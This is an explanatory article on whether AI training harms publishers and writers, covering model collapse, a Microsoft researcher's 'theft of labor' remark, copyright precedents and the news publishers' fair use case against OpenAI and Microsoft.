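If the editor drops the least-read articles, an 8% cut in output might reduce visits by only another 2%. That would lead to a further 2% cut in articles, which would reduce visits by 0.5%, and so on. The cuts add up to 8% ÷ (1 − 0.25), or about 10.7%, so output settles at around 179 articles a month and the site survives.

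If every article attracts the same number of readers, the result is much worse. An article that used to bring in 25,000 visits and earn $500, just covering its cost, now brings in 23,000 visits and earns $460. The site loses money on every article, so output falls from 200 articles to 184, then 169, then 156, and keeps falling until the site closes or finds other income.

The "doom loop" document's prediction therefore depends on how much of its audience a publisher loses when it publishes less, which none of these studies measured. Subscriptions or licensing fees could also break the loop. In this example, an extra $8,000 a month would restore all 200 articles.

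Publishers that try to stop AI companies from using their work can lose traffic. About 75% of the large publishers in Zhao and Berman's study blocked at least one AI crawler. Their traffic fell by about 7% in the six weeks after they did so, perhaps because chatbots mentioned them less often. The estimate was less certain in data that tracked only human visitors, and the effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

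### Have the models become worse?

A model can't work out from old text what a town council decided last night. Somebody has to attend the meeting or get the minutes, and publish the result. If the only newspaper in town closes, a chatbot may have no source to draw on or may repeat an outdated answer. The same applies to a new programming tool if nobody discusses its faults in public.

Another risk is that AI-written text replaces human writing in the training data. Suppose one in every 1,000 documents mentions an obscure fact, and a model learns to mention it equally often. If a developer trains the next model only on 1,000 documents the first one wrote, the chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Once the fact is gone, later models in the chain can't recover it. Researchers call this decline model collapse. Real training sets are much larger,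 but rarer facts can be lost in the same way.

Some AI-written text is already getting into human forums. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) found that words typical of language models became more common in answers on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Part of the increase came from people who had been answering questions before ChatGPT. They might have pasted in a chatbot's answers, used a chatbot to polish their own, or picked up its vocabulary. On Reddit, Ibrahim and Zaki estimated that the share of AI-written posts rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers soon after ChatGPT's release, and English Wikipedia's editors decided to block AI-generated content in March 2026.

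Developers have several ways around these problems:

- **Keeping old data.** When a website declines, its existing articles don't vanish from a developer's files. In the example above, the obscure fact survives if the developer keeps the original documents in the training set.
- **Licensing.** OpenAI made a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024, as Han and colleagues note, and both it and Microsoft pay some publishers. This secures access to material, but a deal with a website's owner doesn't in itself give volunteers a reason to answer another question.
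- **Synthetic data.** A model can write thousands of solutions to a programming problem, and a computer can run them and keep the ones that work. The tests add information that the model didn't have. No such test can establish whether a mayor has resigned.
- **Paid experts.** Companies can hire programmers, doctors or lawyers to write examples and correct answers. That works well for teaching a skill, but it would cost a great deal to cover daily events in every town this way.

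The models' record so far favours the developers. Models kept improving through 2026, with some of the largest gains in programming, even though Stack Overflow had been declining for years. If models needed a steady supply of new forum posts, the damage should have appeared first in programming.

The lost material may still have been valuable, because the models might have improved even faster with it. Developers also used more computing power and better training methods, which could hide a loss from poorer data. And tests of programming or mathematics are poor measures of whether a model can give accurate answers about last week's events in a town without a newspaper. In Fan and colleagues' 2025 experiment, leaving out major publishers mattered mainly in specialised fields, which suggests that any damage would be similarly uneven.

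A more direct test would compare chatbots' answers about towns that recently lost their newspaper with answers about similar towns that still have one. If the "doom loop" document is right, the gap between the two should grow each year after the closure.

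## Is "theft of labor" an accurate description?

Hecht's accusation of theft doesn't depend on the "doom loop". Even if the models keep improving and every newspaper survives, people can still object that companies used their work without asking or paying.

The phrase "largest theft of labor in human history" could be wrong in three ways. Training might not be theft, the companies might have taken something other than labor, or an earlier theft of labor might have been larger.

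### Is it theft?

AI developers mostly didn't ask the people whose writing they copied, didn't pay them, and used the copies to build products that compete with some of them. Kandpal and Raffel (2025) wrote in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that they knew of no payments to the people who created the web text in training sets. Even when a website has a deal, as Reddit does with OpenAI, the money doesn't necessarily reach the people who wrote the posts.

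People use the word "theft" even when nothing physical goes missing. An employer who withholds a month's pay commits wage theft, because the worker has lost money that the employer owed. So the fact that copying a blog post, unlike stealing a bicycle, leaves the owner with the original doesn't by itself make "theft" inaccurate.

That answer works only if the AI companies owed writers something. The employer had agreed to pay, but no AI company had an agreement with the average blogger. If writers have a right to refuse this use of their work or charge for it, a company that ignores that right takes something from them. If they have no such right, a writer who loses readers to a chatbot is in the same position as a candle maker who loses customers to electric light. Calling training theft assumes that the right exists, which the two sides dispute.

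Suleyman's "freeware" remark reflects another defence, that anyone could read much of this material for free. But permission for one use often doesn't cover another. Few people who posted online in 2010 imagined that a company would train a chatbot on their posts, so they can hardly have agreed to it.

People don't usually need permission to use writing in a way the writer didn't foresee. Linguists count words in old forum posts, for example, and nobody accuses them of theft. Training differs because the writer may lose readers or a job to the resulting product. The complaint is therefore much stronger for an illustrator or a journalist than for someone who once wrote a product review.

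Open licences are a better example of permission. Some writers and programmers release their work under terms that allow almost any reuse, and Kandpal and Raffel accept that this arguably reduces the obligation to pay them. Researchers have assembled collections of openly licensed and public-domain text that contain hundreds of billions to trillions of words. "Theft" is a poor description of training on those collections if the developer follows the licences. But some licences, such as Wikipedia's, require credit, and a chatbot's answer may draw on thousands of pages without naming any of them.

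Some website owners have explicitly refused to have their pages copied, using a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away. Kandpal and Raffel criticise this system because it presumes consent until the owner objects, and they cite evidence that companies routinely ignore the objections. Copying a page after its owner has said no is closer to theft than copying it without asking. But only the website's owner controls the file, so someone who posts on a forum has no way to refuse except to stop posting.

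People also learn by reading, usually without paying the full cost of what they read. Kandpal and Raffel, who think AI companies should pay, illustrate this objection with a software engineer who reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, makes the company's products much faster and gets a raise. Nobody would say the engineer owes the blogger part of the raise. If a model also learns general patterns and uses them to write something new, it isn't obvious why its developer should owe anything.

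The best answer is that free learning works because there are limits to how much each person can learn and do. A village may let anyone pick berries in a wood if nobody can carry home more than a basketful, but change the rule when someone brings a harvesting machine. An engineer who learns from a blog can do one job, and may later recommend the blog or write another. A model trained on the blog can answer the same question for millions of people, who then have no reason to visit it.

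Scale alone doesn't settle the matter. If one engineer owes the blogger nothing, a million engineers owe nothing either, however much they earn in total. The berry rule changes because the machine leaves too few berries for everyone else. The comparison therefore depends on whether AI products reduce what writers earn or produce. So far, there is much stronger evidence that writers are losing clicks than that they are writing less.

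Finally, AI models benefit the public, including many of the people whose writing trained them. A programmer who spent years answering questions on Stack Overflow may now use a chatbot every day. This looks a little like compensation, though people who never wrote anything online can use the same chatbot.

Governments take land for roads that everyone can use, and they pay the owners. A public benefit can justify going ahead without each owner's consent, but it doesn't explain why the owners should bear the cost. But paying everyone whose work is used for training might be so expensive that only the richest companies could train models, as Kandpal and Raffel acknowledge. They suggest royalties, which would give contributors a share of a model's revenue as it comes in. Companies would then avoid a huge bill before the model has earned anything, though someone would still have to work out who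 wrote what.

"Theft" is most accurate for training data that a company used despite a refusal, and least accurate for text whose writer chose a licence that allows any use. The writers of most web text neither agreed nor refused, because nobody asked them. For that text, "unpaid use" is accurate, but "theft" is a stronger claim than the arguments can support.

### Does the law protect labor?

American copyright law doesn't protect a work just because it took effort to make. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a Kansas phone company, refused to license its directory listings to Feist, which published directories for larger areas. Feist used them anyway. Its directory contained 1,309 listings identical to Rural's, including four fake ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers.

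Some earlier courts had protected such lists under a doctrine called "sweat of the brow", which treated copyright as a reward for the effort of collecting facts. The justices rejected it because copyright requires originality, meaning that the author created the work independently and with at least a little creativity, and listing names in alphabetical order is not creative.

The justices admitted that it may seem unfair for others to use "the fruit of the compiler's labor" without paying, but they called the result "neither unfair nor unfortunate". They reasoned that copyright exists to promote knowledge, and that later writers would waste time if each had to gather the same facts again.

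As a result, copyright protection has little to do with how much work someone did:

| Work | Effort | What US copyright covers |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper investigation | Months | The wording, but not the facts |
| An alphabetical list of local shops and their phone numbers | Weeks | Probably nothing |
| A funny story on a forum | Ten minutes | The wording |
| A star rating for a film | Seconds | Probably nothing |

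*Feist* doesn't make AI training lawful, because Rural's listings contained no original expression, while a news article contains plenty and developers copy the whole article. But the publishers have to base their copyright claim on the copied wording, not on the work their reporters did to find the facts.

The word "theft" has its own legal difficulty. The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Dowling v. United States* (1985) had sold unauthorised Elvis Presley records by mail. Prosecutors charged him under a law against moving goods worth $5,000 or more across state lines while knowing they were "stolen, converted or taken by fraud". They argued that the records counted as stolen because nobody had paid the owners of the songs.

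The justices disagreed by six votes to three. They held that infringing a copyright "does not easily equate with theft", because the infringer doesn't take physical control of the copyright or completely deprive the owner of its use. A copyright is also a more limited kind of property than a car or a coat. The law lets other people make fair use of a song, for instance, and lets musicians record it without the owner's agreement if they pay a set fee.

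Copyhype's *Is Copyright Infringement Theft* (2010), an article on a copyright law blog, argues that people misuse *Dowling* when they cite it as proof that infringement isn't theft in any sense. It notes that the syllabus, a summary printed above the opinion, has no legal authority, but the sentence about theft appears in the opinion as well. Still, the justices were interpreting one criminal statute, and courts read such statutes narrowly so that nobody goes to prison under a vague law. The justices also accepted that people may "colloquially link" infringement with wrongful taking, which is roughly how Hecht used the word "theft". Dowling didn't appeal his convictions for copyright infringement, so the ruling doesn't show that what he did was harmless.

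The U.S. Supreme Court came closer to protecting labor in *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918). The Associated Press gathered news at its member newspapers' shared expense. Its rival, International News Service, copied stories from the members' bulletin boards and early editions in eastern cities and telegraphed them to its customers. Because of the time difference, its customers in the west could print the stories as early as the Associated Press's members there.

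The stories had no copyright, and the majority agreed that nobody owns the news as against the public. But it treated fresh news as "quasi property" between competitors. It said International News Service was trying to "reap where it has not sown", and upheld an order against the practice.

International News Service argued that the Associated Press gave up its rights when it published the news. The majority answered that abandonment depends on intent, and that a newspaper that publishes a story for its readers doesn't mean to give competitors the right to sell it. The majority also warned that unlimited copying could make news gathering so unprofitable that the service would end. The "supply chain" argument in the Microsoft document, made more than a century later, is close to this warning.

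Even so, the protection was narrow. Readers could still pass the news on, and a rival agency could use a story as a tip if it checked the facts itself. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote separately, would have let International News Service publish the stories if it credited the Associated Press. Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that knowledge generally becomes "free as the air to common use" once someone publishes it, even if it took money and labor to produce.

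This rule wouldn't help most of the people Hecht was writing about, because they don't compete with AI companies to sell fresh news. The closest modern equivalent to the 1918 case is a chatbot that summarises this morning's exclusive for people who would otherwise have bought the newspaper. Training on ten-year-old articles is much less similar. The decision also no longer binds courts directly, because the Supreme Court abolished general federal common law in 1938, but some states have kept versions of the rule.

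The news plaintiffs tried one of those versions, but in April 2025 Stein dismissed their "hot news" claims with prejudice, so they can't bring them again (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein issues opinion rejecting most of OpenAI's motion to dismiss claims*, 2025). His opinion covers both their articles and the product recommendations in the Times's Wirecutter section (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). In *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling*, McCarthy attributes the dismissal to preemption, the rule that the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are really complaints about copying.

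Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on its articles, which is about as close as a legal claim gets to "theft of labor". In December 2025 Stein ruled that the Copyright Act preempted this claim too, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Copyright doesn't protect labor, and the Copyright Act can also block state laws that might.

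Hecht's moral complaint is therefore wider than the publishers' legal one. It covers far more people and includes contributions that took effort but don't qualify for copyright. It also concerns the people who did the work rather than the owners who are suing over it. A newspaper usually owns what its staff reporters write, so the publishers could win every remaining claim without any of the money reaching a reporter.

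### Was it the largest in history?

Kandpal and Raffel made the best attempt to measure the labor in training data. They estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data for 64 language models, released between 2016 and 2024, from scratch. To keep their estimates low, they assumed that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

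At that speed, a 70,000-word novel takes about 39 hours to write and costs $150. By the same estimate, writing Encyclopaedia Britannica costs $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on one edition, not counting printing. Kandpal and Raffel calculated that their own paper should have taken about two hours to write, but noted in a footnote that it took "considerably longer".

Even with these assumptions, the data would have cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model studied. For GPT-4 it would have cost 300 times as much, and for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train, 6,000 times. Of the ten organisations whose revenue was compared with the cost of the data, eight would have had to spend more than 10% of their annual revenue, and three more than a full year's revenue.

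The same method works for a hypothetical training set of 10 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and the calculation assumes that each one averages 0.75 words.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 10 trillion × 0.75 | 7.5 trillion |
| Hours of writing | 7.5 trillion ÷ 1,800 words an hour | 4.2 billion |
| Cost | 4.2 billion × $3.85 | $16 billion |

That is about two million people working full time for a year. The real figure could be much higher. A journalist who takes an eight-hour day to report and write a 1,000-word article produces 125 words an hour, and at that pace the training set would represent 60 billion hours of work. But some of the text may be repeated, machine-written, out of copyright or covered by a licence, and that text shouldn't count towards a theft.

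American slavery alone is enough to test the claim. The 1860 census counted about 3.95 million enslaved people. If two-thirds of them worked 3,000 hours a year, and the rest were too young, old or ill to work, enslavers took about 7.9 billion hours of labor that year. The 4.2 billion hours in the training set equal little more than six months of that labor.

Measured in hours, AI training is almost certainly not the largest theft of labor in history. The US censuses from 1790 to 1860, with the years between them filled in, add up to roughly 136 million years of enslavement. Under the same assumptions, that comes to about 270 billion hours, or 65 times the hours spent writing the training set. The two totals would be equal only if people had written the training set at about 27 words an hour. This comparison leaves out slavery before 1790 and in every other country, including Brazil and the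 Caribbean colonies.

The comparison in money depends on the wage. At $3.85 an hour for both, the training set is worth $16 billion and the slave labor about $1 trillion. If every word in the training set cost as much as a word in Britannica, about 80 cents, the training set would be worth $6 trillion, more than the slave labor. But that would price every forum post like an encyclopedia entry while valuing the work of enslaved people at close to the minimum wage.

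Another problem with using these totals as the size of a theft is that Kandpal and Raffel estimated the cost of producing the text, but an AI company needs only a copy. Someone who buys a novel for $15 doesn't pay for the full year the novelist spent writing it, because other readers share the cost. A fair price for training on the novel could therefore be far below what it cost to write, though it might be above $15, since an ordinary reader can't turn the book into a product for millions of people.

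Hecht's superlative is most plausible if it refers to the number of people affected. Nobody knows how many people wrote the text in a large training set, partly because most web pages don't identify their authors in a form software can read. The total is probably in the hundreds of millions, many times the number of people enslaved in the United States in 1860.

But the number of victims is a poor measure of a theft's size. Someone who stole a cent from each of the world's eight billion people would have more victims than any other thief in history, but would have taken only $80 million. If 500 million people wrote the invented training set, each contributed an average of about eight hours of writing, worth $32 at Kandpal and Raffel's wage. Contributions would vary widely, since a novelist may have contributed years of work and a casual commenter a few minutes.

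Coercion makes slavery different in kind, whatever the totals are. Enslaved people couldn't refuse the work or leave, and enslavers used violence to make them do it and could sell their children. Without slavery, they would have had their working lives to themselves. Bloggers chose to write and could stop whenever they liked. A company that copied a blog years later may have owed its author money or a chance to refuse, but it didn't take any of the author's time. The author would have spent the same evenings writing the same posts if nobody had ever trained a language model.

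## What weight can his words carry in court?

Copyright protects the wording of the publishers' articles, not the labor behind them, so Judge Stein can't hold anyone liable for a "theft of labor". The publishers' lawyers still opened their brief with Hecht. Wilkins quotes them as arguing that admissions like his "eviscerate" the fair use defence. Steven Lieberman, one of the lawyers, says the evidence shows that the companies knew they were doing wrong. According to Colliander, Microsoft responds that Hecht's comments are one employee's opinion, not a legal analysis or the company's position.

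Microsoft's strongest argument is that Hecht wasn't giving a legal analysis. Its other two arguments matter less than they seem to, because a court can consider what an employee wrote even if the company disagrees with it.

### Can the publishers use his words as evidence?

American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement someone made outside court that a party offers as proof that its content is true. The speaker wasn't under oath, and the other side couldn't ask questions. But under Rule 801(d)(2)(D) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an employee's statement doesn't count as hearsay if:

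1. the other side offers it against the employer;
2. the speaker worked for that employer at the time;
3. it concerned a matter within the scope of the speaker's job.

Hecht's documents easily meet the first two conditions. Microsoft could contest the third, since his job was applied science, not copyright law. That objection might work against his remark about fair use, but it is weaker against what he wrote about the economics of training data, because he advises the company on data markets and the value of data. The rule doesn't require him to have had authority to speak for Microsoft or his managers to have agreed with him.

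A statement that gets past the hearsay rule is still only evidence. Microsoft can contradict it with other witnesses or ask Hecht to explain it. By contrast, a fact that a company formally concedes in its court filings generally binds it for the rest of the case.

The rule also applies only against the speaker's own employer. The publishers can use Hecht's remarks against Microsoft, but they would need another legal basis to use them against OpenAI, even if he was describing OpenAI's conduct. For the same reason, the messages of OpenAI's Nick Turley and Greg Brockman are easier to use against OpenAI than against Microsoft.

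The publishers could also offer a document to show that Microsoft had received a warning, whether or not the warning was correct. The hearsay rule doesn't restrict that use. But they would need to show who read it, and no press account names a recipient.

### Does his opinion on fair use matter?

In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may settle disputed facts about a use, but judges decide, as a legal question, whether those facts amount to fair use. Hecht's view that a win for the defendants would make a "mockery" of fair use therefore has almost no weight on that question. Even a copyright professor generally can't testify that a use is or isn't fair.

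Lieberman's comment raises the separate question of whether a company loses the defence if it knew it was behaving badly. *Google v. Oracle* is discouraging for the publishers here too. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, Oracle's programming platform, for its Android phones. Google won even though Oracle relied on a 2010 email in which a Google engineer concluded that the company needed to negotiate a licence.

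The justices called scepticism about the role of bad faith "justifiable" and quoted a judge's remark that copyright is "not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved". They didn't rule out bad faith altogether, but said it couldn't change the result in that case, given the strength of Google's other arguments.

The publishers can still make a limited argument about bad faith. Stein must follow the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, which treated bad faith as part of the first fair use factor in *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004). In that case, critics of a self-help organisation had published extracts from its confidential course manual. The judges assumed the critics knew they had obtained it improperly and counted that against them, but sided with them on fair use anyway. So even if Stein decides that Hecht's documents show bad faith, that finding is unlikely to outweigh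 the rest of the analysis.

### What did each side ask the judge to decide?

OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September, begins with the principle that nobody owns facts. It cites *Feist* for the point that copyright's main purpose isn't to reward authors' labor. If Stein accepts that argument, whether Hecht is right about the labor would make no difference to the case.

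OpenAI then applies the four fair use factors to training. It says that:

- training extracts patterns of language and facts, whereas the publishers wrote their articles for people to read;
- news articles are mostly factual, and some, such as a 1976 television schedule for the Winter Olympics, contain hardly anything that copyright protects;
- copying whole articles was reasonable because ChatGPT isn't designed to show them to users;
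- the publishers have suffered no harm that copyright law recognises.

Microsoft filed its own motion the same day, asking for judgment on all the claims the Times and the Daily News group had brought against it. Axios reported that Microsoft's arguments about Copilot were similar to OpenAI's about ChatGPT.

The publishers' brief divides the copying into five stages, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site that compared the motions: acquiring the articles, training on them, "grounding" (looking up articles to answer a user's question), the answers themselves, and a fifth stage that remains redacted. For now, the publishers are seeking judgment on grounding and answers against Microsoft alone, because a motion to sanction OpenAI is pending. That makes Hecht more useful to them, since his employer is the defendant on the claims closest to the "doom loop".

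The two sides also chose very different numbers to describe the dispute:

| Figure | What it measures | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8 million | Articles the publishers are suing over | The publishers |
| 6.3 million | Articles used in training | The publishers' experts, according to OpenAI |
| 24 in 20 million | Word-for-word reproductions found in a sample of ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI's expert |
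| Under 2.6% | Articles that models partly reproduced when experts tried to force them to | The publishers' experts, according to OpenAI |

The first two figures are about what went into the models and the last two are about what came out, so they don't contradict each other. A company could copy every article the Times ever published without showing users a sentence from them. The main question in the case is whether the copying was legal.

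OpenAI's figure of 24 is about one reproduction in every 833,000 conversations. But that sample includes people asking for recipes, computer code and help with homework, so the rate among conversations about the news must be higher. Like Microsoft's count of shared passages in Copilot conversations, OpenAI's figure also leaves out summaries that reword an article. It is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely acts as a free archive of old articles, but very weak evidence about whether ChatGPT replaces news sites.

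The publishers' experts tried much harder to extract articles. They used more than 250 million prompts and some models that the public can't use. From the small share of articles they could partly reproduce, they got less than 4.4% of the text on average, according to OpenAI. In the lawsuit over Google's book search, which Google won, the plaintiffs' experts extracted 16%.

OpenAI says there is no evidence that it copied about 4.5 million of the 10.8 million articles. Of the rest, the Times and the Daily News group are asking Stein to rule now only on articles where at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. They would leave weaker matches to a jury, according to PPC Land.

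### Could his remarks help to prove market harm?

Hecht's claim that AI "destroys its supply chain" could matter most under the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the work. Fair use is a defence, so the defendants generally carry the burden of proving it. The publishers may not have to prove that AI has ruined them if they can stop the defendants from showing that it does no harm.

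OpenAI has a strong answer in a Second Circuit ruling on Google's book search, *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). Google had scanned millions of books and let people search them and read short snippets. The judges accepted that this might cost authors some sales. They gave the example of a student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds it in a snippet and no longer needs the book. The author loses a sale, but the student took only a fact, which the author doesn't own.

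The same reasoning weakens Microsoft's click-through data as evidence. If someone asks Copilot who won an election and doesn't click on the Times article, the Times loses a reader but nothing that copyright protects. If Copilot retells a long investigation closely enough to copy its expression, that loss counts under copyright law. Neither a click-through rate nor Hecht's statement about the supply chain shows which kind of loss occurred.

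OpenAI also disputes that the publishers have lost readers. Its economist, Avi Goldfarb, studied individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the Times, the Daily News group or Ziff Davis. The publishers' experts criticised his method but, according to OpenAI, did no empirical study of their own. The Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025, so it does not appear to be going out of business.

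Goldfarb's result and Microsoft's data can both be right, because he studied ChatGPT and Microsoft studied its own chatbot. A large newspaper with loyal subscribers can also grow while smaller sites that depend on search traffic shrink. In August 2026, the Times reported a 20.7% rise in digital advertising revenue. The next day, Ziff Davis wrote down the value of its health media business by $54.8 million as advertising revenue fell, according to PPC Land, though this doesn't show that AI caused the fall.

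An older theory of market harm rests on lost licensing fees and doesn't depend on clicks. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit ruled against an oil company whose researchers photocopied articles from scientific journals, partly because the publishers could have sold it licences. The news publishers can point to the AI companies that already pay for news, including Microsoft. Hecht's complaint that people are not "compensated" for the use of their work fits this theory, but his memo isn't needed to establish that most of them weren't paid.

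### How did judges treat training in 2025?

In June 2025, two federal trial judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other in cases about training AI on books. Both called the training highly transformative, but they disagreed about the kind of harm that concerned Hecht.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use. He ruled that scanning the millions of printed books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that building a permanent library from the more than seven million pirated copies it had downloaded was not. Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. The settlement is a poor precedent for the idea that AI companies must pay to train, since Alsup had already decided that question in Anthropic's favour.

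In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but mainly because the 13 authors had brought so little evidence of harm. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many other cases. His main concern was market dilution, meaning that a model trained on books might produce so many competing books that the originals lose sales, even if none of the new ones copies a sentence.

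| Type of harm | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces the books | The authors didn't claim that it did so for users | The model could reproduce only about 50 words at most |
| Authors lose fees for training licences | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| AI output competes with the books | Doesn't count | Could decide the case, but the authors lacked evidence |

Alsup compared AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which may also produce rivals for existing authors. Chhabria rejected that comparison because a model lets one person produce competing work on an enormous scale. His view is much closer to the warning, in the document Hecht probably wrote, that AI could disrupt the employment of "the very people" whose data trained it.

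The defendants and the publishers both cite *Kadrey*. OpenAI cites Chhabria on the transformative purpose of training, while the publishers cite his suggestion that news may be especially vulnerable to dilution. The publishers calculate that generating a million 500-word articles with OpenAI's models would cost about $6,800, according to PPC Land, and describe a company with four employees that runs 200 AI-written publications. These examples are better evidence that AI articles are cheap to produce in bulk than that readers have abandoned newspapers for them.

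Stein doesn't have to follow either judge. According to Axios, the Times argues that he should instead apply rulings from the U.S. Supreme Court and the Second Circuit. The Times also argues, Axios reports, that the authors in California, unlike the publishers, hadn't shown that AI output competed with their work. OpenAI's September memorandum in the news case relies on both California rulings and cites no appeals court decision on training a language model.

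### Which remarks carry the most weight?

The phrases that made the headlines are mostly the least useful in court.

| Evidence | Kind of statement | Likely weight |
|---|---|---|
| "mockery" of fair use | Opinion about the law | Almost none on fair use |
| "largest theft of labor" | Moral judgement, with a qualification | Very little on fair use, perhaps some on knowledge |
| People "will soon consider" training a theft | Forecast of public opinion | Very little |
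| AI "destroys its supply chain" | Economic claim | Some on market harm, if Hecht had facts behind it |
| "doom loop" | Claim about Microsoft's own strategy | Some on market harm |
| Click-through data | Measurement | More, if the lost clicks involve protected expression |

Hecht's economic claims would carry more weight if the full documents show that he based them on Microsoft's data, because the claims would then help explain how the company understood its own measurements. If he was reasoning from general principles, the publishers could get the same argument from an economist, who would at least have to show the calculations.

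At summary judgment, Stein can't choose between two reasonable readings of the evidence. When he considers either side's motion, he has to read an ambiguous document in the other side's favour. Hecht's qualified remarks are therefore more useful to the publishers for getting to a trial than for winning without one.

A jury might react to the phrase "largest theft of labor in human history" much more strongly than a judge would. Microsoft could ask Stein to exclude it under Rule 403, which lets a judge keep out evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. That request would be reasonable if the publishers wanted the phrase only for its effect on jurors, but harder to justify if they used it to show what Microsoft knew.

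### Could his warning increase the damages?

Someone who copies a protected work without permission or a defence is liable for ordinary copyright infringement even if they thought the copying was allowed. But knowing it wasn't can make the infringement wilful, which raises the maximum award.

Copyright owners who meet certain registration requirements can ask for statutory damages, which don't require proof of their losses. These damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. The total therefore depends heavily on the number of works. The publishers want Stein to count each article as a separate work, rather than each issue of a newspaper.

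The Times is suing over 6,030,928 articles from 1928 to 2024. If it published one issue a day, that is about 35,400 issues. If every article qualified and every copy was infringing, the totals would be:

| Award per work | Counting articles | Counting issues |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | $4.5 billion | $27 million |
| $30,000 | $181 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $150,000 | $905 billion | $5.3 billion |

An award near the top of the table is unlikely, because many articles may not qualify and a jury can choose any amount in the range. Still, counting articles instead of issues changes the total by a factor of about 170, while a finding of wilfulness raises the maximum only fivefold.

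Federal courts in New York treat infringement as wilful if the defendant knew it was infringing, or was reckless or deliberately blind about the owner's rights. Hecht's documents help the publishers only partly, because someone can believe a practice is morally theft without knowing that it infringes copyright.

His 2023 warning came after OpenAI had trained GPT-4, so it could matter only for later copying, and only if someone with influence over that copying read it. Microsoft can also argue that it reasonably believed training was fair use. Two federal judges have since concluded that other companies' training was fair use.

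The book authors say they have more direct evidence. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation that is itself suing, claims in *Unsealed Briefs in Authors’ Case v. Microsoft/OpenAI* (2026) that top executives knew their "mass book piracy" was illegal. Knowing that a file comes from a pirate library is specific knowledge about that copy, whereas Hecht objected to the whole practice of training on people's work without paying them. His objection would apply just as much to an article on a free website.

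The publishers also accuse OpenAI of removing copyright information, such as authors' names, from articles before training. The removal is a violation only if it was intentional. OpenAI says its software lost some of that information as a side effect of separating readable text from web code. Hecht's quoted remarks don't address that process.

### Where does the case stand?

Both sides filed their replies to the September motions on 23 October 2026. OpenAI's 37-page brief again relies on the transformative purpose of training and the 24 reproductions, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that the publishers answered in 76 pages that neither training nor looking up their articles is fair use. They argued that the companies want to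 be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

The publishers also denied giving OpenAI an implied licence, meaning permission that a court infers from someone's conduct. OpenAI claims one only for ChatGPT's web browsing, not for training. It points out that Times employees discussed its browsing software on 1 April 2023, nine days after OpenAI had announced it and explained how to block it, but that the newspaper waited almost a year to block it. OpenAI uses these internal discussions to argue that the Times knew and didn't object, much as the publishers use internal documents to argue that Microsoft knew it was doing harm.

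On 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and organisations that aren't parties to the case. Hendrix lists Digital Content Next, the Hollywood writers' unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz among the plaintiffs' supporters, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several library associations among the defendants'. The Wikimedia Foundation, whose volunteers Hecht spent years studying, supported neither side.

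The US Justice Department supported OpenAI in a brief filed the day before the September motions, arguing that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers, according to Axios. Hecht's warnings would carry less weight under that argument even if they were accurate, because it allows for harm to publishers. Several of the amicus briefs also dispute the market dilution theory, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, written while the publishers were waiting for a ruling.

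By late November Stein had not ruled. The book authors and the defendants had finished their written arguments, but he had yet to schedule a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). Stein will decide the authors' case on facts the parties have agreed on, so disputes over how to read an internal document should matter less there.

If Stein rules that training is fair use, Hecht's remarks about training will have little legal use, though the "doom loop" document could still matter to the claims about Copilot's answers. If Stein sends the fair use question to trial, the publishers can try to put Hecht's words before a jury. If he rules for the publishers on liability, what Microsoft knew will matter mainly in deciding how much it has to pay.
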